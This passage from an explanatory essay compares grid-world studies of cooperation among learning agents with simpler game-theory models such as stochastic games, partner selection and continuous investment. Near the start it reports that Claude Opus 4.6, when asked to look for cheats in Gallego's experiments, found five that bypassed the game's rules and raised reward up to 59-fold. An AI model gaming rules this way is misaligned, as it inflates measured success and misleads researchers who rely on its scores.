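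The explanation is plausible, although equality is not a reliable sign. In a later experiment, one method produced programs in which all ten agents cleaned and nobody ate. Everyone lost the same amount, so the equality score was a perfect 1. The 54 per cent gain also rests on only three separate runs per condition, and the ranges of results overlapped.

Good scores on all the measures do not guarantee honest play either. Gallego found no cheating in the main experiments, but when he explicitly asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, it found five. Some of them bypassed the rules of the game and raised reward up to 59-fold while improving the social measures.

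### Who takes the cleaning shift

The later experiment, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), added a second language-model agent that rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and tools. This agent tried to maximise the group's efficiency in some runs and the return of the worst-off player in others. The table gives averages for Cleanup over two runs per condition.

| Model and target | Efficiency | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
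|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude, efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude, worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When efficiency was the target, the programs assigned some agents to clean permanently. When the target was how well the worst-off agent did, three of the four runs produced a rota, and in the fourth all the agents switched together between cleaning and eating. A rota needs only a clock and the agents' numbers. With ten agents and three cleaners per shift, agents 0, 1 and 2 might clean first, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on, until each has worked three shifts in ten. For Gemini, sharing the work this way reduced the group's efficiency by only about 1 per cent.

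In Gathering, by contrast, programs written only for efficiency already gave the agents nearly equal rewards, because no agent had to do unrewarded work for the others.

A repeated choice between "clean" and "eat" could represent such a rota, but not how to divide the map or when to walk to the river. However, the programs do not show that self-interested agents would cooperate. Gallego writes that cooperation in these experiments is "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". As in Gathering, no agent could choose a different program.

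When the target was efficiency, the worst-off Gemini agent lost 211 points per episode, so it would have done better by standing still. The rota removes that loss but not the temptation to defect. An agent that skipped its shifts would lose no points for cleaning and have more time to eat, while the other nine kept the river fairly clean. A rota that depends only on the clock and each agent's number cannot respond to such an agent. Gallego leaves agents with different programs for future work. A simple first test would be to run nine copies of a successful program alongside one program that never cleans, and see which earns more.

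## What simpler models with state, time or movement can reproduce

A modeller could describe a rota for cleaning a river without mapping the river. A critic of grid worlds might argue that the same is true of most behaviour found in them, and that if a two-move model with one added feature also produces the behaviour, the maps and neural networks only make the explanation harder to see. Leibo and colleagues accept that the simpler model should be preferred if both lead to the same conclusions.

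The definition of a sequential social dilemma also covers more small models than the contrast with payoff tables suggests. A Markov game can qualify with only two states, and its players may still choose between "cooperate" and "defect". The disagreement is therefore about whether players should choose cooperation directly or have to learn the moves that produce it.

### Effort that comes in degrees

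In the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses how much to invest, and the partner gains more from the investment than the investor loses. In 1998 Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy called raise-the-stakes, which starts with a small investment and increases it when the partner matches it. Suppose each unit invested takes 1 point from the investor and gives the partner 2, and full cooperation means investing 10 units. A player who can only cooperate fully or defect loses 10 points by cooperating with a defector in the first round, while a player who starts with one unit loses 1.

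Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli (2002) studied players who invest more after a round with a high payoff. They found, through mathematical analysis and simulation, that cooperation could grow gradually from almost nothing and then persist. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents applied a similar idea on a grid, using their own rewards to judge their partners. Killingback and Doebeli's model had no grid, so graded reciprocity can arise without one.

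However, the modeller has already put every contribution on one scale. On the irrigation channel, where one neighbour mends leaks and another keeps strictly to the allotted hours, the modeller would have to convert both into units of investment before the game began.

### A game that gets worse

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) keeps the choice between cooperating and defecting but lets the players' moves change the next round's payoffs. In its main two-player example, a player who cooperates always gives up 1, and the partner gains 2 in the first game or 1.2 in the second. They play the first game in the next round only if both have just cooperated.

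A player following win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The table shows what a player earns by defecting once when both players otherwise follow this rule.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect once, payoffs never change | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect once, payoffs get worse | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

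Both players defect in round 2 because their moves in round 1 differed. They cooperate in round 3, but in the changing version they are still in the poorer game. Defecting once breaks even if the first game never changes, and loses 0.8 if it does. With benefits b₁ and b₂ and cost c, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when

$$2b_1 - b_2 \geq 2c$$

compared with b ≥ 2c in a game that stays the same.

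Hilbe and colleagues tested whether players would find this strategy by simulating 100 players who tended to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally tried a strategy at random. Each strategy specified a move for every combination of current game and previous moves, so there were 256 possible strategies. Populations soon cooperated almost fully in the changing game, but not in either game on its own.

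Cooperation also depended on how the game changed. Of the eight simplest transition rules, only two produced cooperation. In both, mutual cooperation moved the players to the richer game and mutual defection moved them to the poorer one.

In a four-player version with five states, Hilbe and colleagues varied how soon defection reduced the value of cooperating. Players cooperated 90 per cent of the time when the damage was immediate, 77 per cent when it was gradual, 68 per cent when it was delayed and 15 per cent when there was none. This fits the general idea behind Cleanup and Harvest, but selfish learners failed in those games, whereas players here cooperated most of the time even when the damage was delayed. The model includes the delay but not the problem of temporal credit assignment, because a strategy's full long-run payoff determines whether others copy it.

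Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019) found in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* that environmental feedback can also help when players interact only with their neighbours, by significantly lowering the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs to evolve. Such an environment can be simple to specify, as in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, where six probabilities describe all the changes between two states.

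### How much patience cooperation needs

A changing environment can turn one kind of dilemma into another. The next table gives long-run average payoffs per round for players who always cooperate or always defect. It uses two pairs of benefits, Hilbe and colleagues' 2 and 1.2 and a second pair of 5 and 2, each with a cost of 1.

| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit always 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
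| Benefit 2, or 1.2 after any defection | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Benefit always 5 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Benefit 5, or 2 after any defection | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

With the first pair of benefits, greed falls from 1 to 0.2, but the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the second pair, the game becomes a Stag Hunt because a permanent defector spoils the resource it exploits.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the second pair to study independent learners. An agent whose partner always cooperates saves 1 by defecting once, then receives 2 instead of 5 in the next round. Cooperation is therefore better when the discounted loss, 3γ, exceeds 1, which requires γ > 1/3. The partner need not retaliate, because the penalty comes from the change in the environment. With Hilbe and colleagues' benefits, the loss is only 0.8, which is less than the 1 saved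 even for a perfectly patient player, so cooperation in their example also depends on reciprocity.

Geng and colleagues proved that a set of policies is stable under learning if each move they prescribe is strictly better for the agent than the alternative, given what everyone does afterwards. The condition applies to both Q-learning and actor-critic learning.

They also applied it to a repeated game in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ > c/(b − c), while tit-for-tat is not, because an agent playing against it does better by always cooperating or always defecting. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, their agents began as defectors and learned win-stay, lose-shift from their own rewards.

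This result qualifies the earlier finding that selfish learners seldom discover reciprocity. The payoffs in the LOLA experiments are equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from every outcome. With these payoffs, the formula requires γ to exceed 1 for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable, but Foerster and colleagues used 0.96. Their ordinary learners may have defected partly because this strategy, the form of reciprocity that learners find most easily, was unstable.

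Geng and colleagues' simulations of these mechanisms all used γ = 0.999, far above the thresholds. The simulations show that agents can move from defection to cooperation, but provide little evidence about how agents learn close to a threshold.

In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied a public good that may collapse. They found that if the possible collapse is severe and distant enough, sufficient concern for the future can change the kind of game the players face.

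In an invented example, two players earn the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 while a resource lasts. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the resource collapses before the next round. After a collapse, each player loses 5 in every later round.

| Discount factor γ | Equilibria in which each player always makes the same move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Mutual defection |
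| Between 0.56 and 0.71 | Mutual defection and mutual cooperation |
| Above 0.71 | Mutual cooperation |

A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately but risks losing 8 in every later round. This trade-off sets the lower threshold. Above the higher threshold, a player does better by cooperating even with a defector, because this halves the risk. If a collapse only reduced payoffs to zero, mutual defection would remain an equilibrium however patient the players were.

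*Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the study, describes players that adapt using an actor-critic learning rule, whose dynamics resemble those of evolutionary game theory. Barfuss and colleagues found that in large groups, the severity of collapse needed to change the type of game approaches a fixed amount per actor. This amount does not depend on how productive contributions are, which researchers usually regard as the source of the dilemma.

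In all these models, patience makes cooperation easier to sustain because the benefit of cooperating comes later. In Gathering, however, removing a rival brought a delayed gain, so patient agents defected more, which is the opposite of what someone would predict from the small models.

### Keeping or leaving a partner

Cooperators can also do well by meeting one another more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a population in which each agent learns only one number, its probability of cooperating, and the researchers set the rule for changing partners. Under this rule, called Out-for-Tat, an agent keeps its partner only if both have cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one at random.

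Suppose half the population cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. An agent that defects in the first of two rounds always gets a new partner, who cooperates 50 per cent of the time on average. An agent that cooperates keeps any partner who also cooperated, and most of those partners come from the cooperative half, so its second-round partner cooperates 66 per cent of the time on average. The difference of 0.16 equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population.

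In this game, a partner's cooperation is worth b and cooperating costs c in each round. Over two rounds, the incentive to cooperate is therefore

$$b \times \text{variance} - 2c$$

With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the incentive is 0.28. If everyone cooperated exactly half the time, it would be −0.2, because changing partners would make no difference. Since the variance cannot exceed 1/4, the incentive can be positive over two rounds only if b is more than 8c, rather than the 4c that Russell and colleagues state. The required ratio of b to c is lower in longer episodes.

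Russell and colleagues also proved that the reverse rule, keeping a pair together only if both have defected, works equally well over two rounds. It lets cooperators move on while defectors stay paired with each other. If pairs always stay together or always separate, average learning leads to universal defection. Always staying together fails here because each agent acts on a single probability, whatever its partner did, so the model leaves out reciprocity.

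Chance variation matters more in this model than the formula suggests. In one set of simulations, the initial variance was 0.05, which gives an incentive of 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05. The average dynamics would therefore have reduced cooperation at first, but a cluster of cooperators emerged. In other simulations, all agents started with a probability of one half, and a higher learning rate created enough variation for a cluster of cooperators to form. The higher rate also made Russell and colleagues' mathematical approximation less accurate.

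### Learning where to go

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) did the reverse, fixing whether each agent contributed and letting it learn where to move. On a ring of 64 patches, 448 cooperators produced a resource, which lowered their own reward, and 192 defectors only consumed it. The resource spread slowly between patches, and sharing a patch with more agents reduced an agent's reward.

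Each agent saw its own patch and the two beside it, and could stay, move left or move right. It learned with a table of value estimates rather than a neural network. Zhang and Zhao stopped the learning after 200 episodes and measured the results over ten training runs.

| Who learned | Clustering of cooperators | Benefit from the resource | Cost of crowding | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
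| No one, all moved at random | 0.94 | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 0.94 | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Cooperators only | 24.7 | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 7.9 | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |

Agents spread at random would have a clustering value near 1. Cooperators learned to gather on rich patches, but total production did not depend on where they stood, so gathering produced little extra benefit and much more crowding. Zhang and Zhao penalized agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others, which raised welfare to 2,203 when both types learned and to 2,038 when only cooperators did.

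The label "cooperator" refers only to producing the resource, but the same agents made one another worse off by where they chose to stand. Letting fixed cooperators and defectors move thus created a second dilemma, over crowding.

The model also reproduces an effect that Melting Pot tests for, in which agents' behavior depends on the partners they trained with. When Zhang and Zhao added trained defectors to cooperators that had learned alongside defectors, clustering fell from 11.0 to 7.9. When they added the same defectors to cooperators that had trained with randomly moving defectors, clustering rose from 24.7 to 45.6 and welfare dropped from 1,759 to 883.

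A small model also made it easier to test an explanation for the clustering. Zhang and Zhao reduced the learned tables to a short rule. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, for example, cooperators moved towards that neighbour 71 per cent of the time and away from it 8 per cent. The rule still produced clusters, but when Zhang and Zhao made movement in either direction equally likely, strong clustering disappeared in all 50 test runs and welfare returned to about its random level.

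### What the small models leave out

| Model | Set by the modeller | What players learn or copy | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma | One scale of investment | How to respond to the previous round | Mathematical analysis and simulation |
| Hilbe and colleagues | Two moves and how payoffs change | One of 256 strategies | Equilibrium condition and simulation |
| Barfuss and colleagues | Two moves and the risk of collapse | How often to cooperate | Analysis of equilibria |
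| Geng and colleagues | Two moves and what agents observe | When to cooperate | Proofs of stability and simulation |
| Russell and colleagues | Two moves and when pairs separate | One probability of cooperating | Proofs about average learning and simulation |
| Zhang and Zhao | Who contributes | Where to move | Simulation |

These models explain more clearly than a grid world why cooperation is advantageous under environmental feedback, graded effort or assortment. Adding a map would do little for a researcher who wanted only to show that a deteriorating resource can support cooperation.

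But players in Hilbe and colleagues' model cannot discover strategies beyond the 256 it includes. The wolves that waited beside their prey found a way to cooperate that nobody had listed, as did the agents that kept others out of a patch of apples, if exclusion counts as cooperation. A modeller can add such behaviour to a small model, but usually only after seeing it somewhere else.

The small models also make cooperation and defection equally easy to carry out. Leibo and colleagues point out that cooperation may require coordination, as when an agent stands aside in a narrow corridor to let a partner pass, but so may defection, as when an agent blocks a rival's way. They add that agents often learn whether to cooperate while they are still learning how, and that it may be hard to learn to cooperate effectively with a partner intent on defecting. The opposite effects of network size in Gathering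 and Wolfpack depend on such differences in difficulty, which the small models leave out.

In these two-move models, cooperating also means the same thing in every state, whereas opening an irrigation gate may be theft on one day and flood protection on another. A modeller could label the moves separately for each state, but would have to know in advance how circumstances change what the act means.

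### The cost of a richer model

Researchers who use grid worlds must also choose a map, a learning algorithm and a way to train the agents, and these choices can produce an effect by themselves. In the commons game, for example, Caftory and colleagues found that the apples recovered with one algorithm but not with another.

Small models have this problem too. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners can keep cooperating in a one-round game where defection always gives a higher payoff, if they start with optimistic estimates and explore too little. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this can happen when they make fewer than about 29 per cent of their moves at random. Someone who saw only the cooperation rate might conclude that the agents had solved the dilemma.

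The amount of training can also reverse a comparison. After 200 episodes, Zhang and Zhao's agents had higher welfare when both types learned at the same rate than when only cooperators learned. By episodes 1,400 to 1,600, welfare was lower when both learned (1,587 compared with 1,731), although only three runs per condition lasted that long. With some learning rates, clusters travelled around the ring in all ten runs at episode 200, but appeared and disappeared as training continued.

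Such problems are much easier to find in a model that runs quickly. Zhang and Zhao tested 225 combinations of learning rates in about 2,400 training runs. The main evidence that a payoff table is not enough comes from Gathering and Wolfpack, and it has been tested much less.
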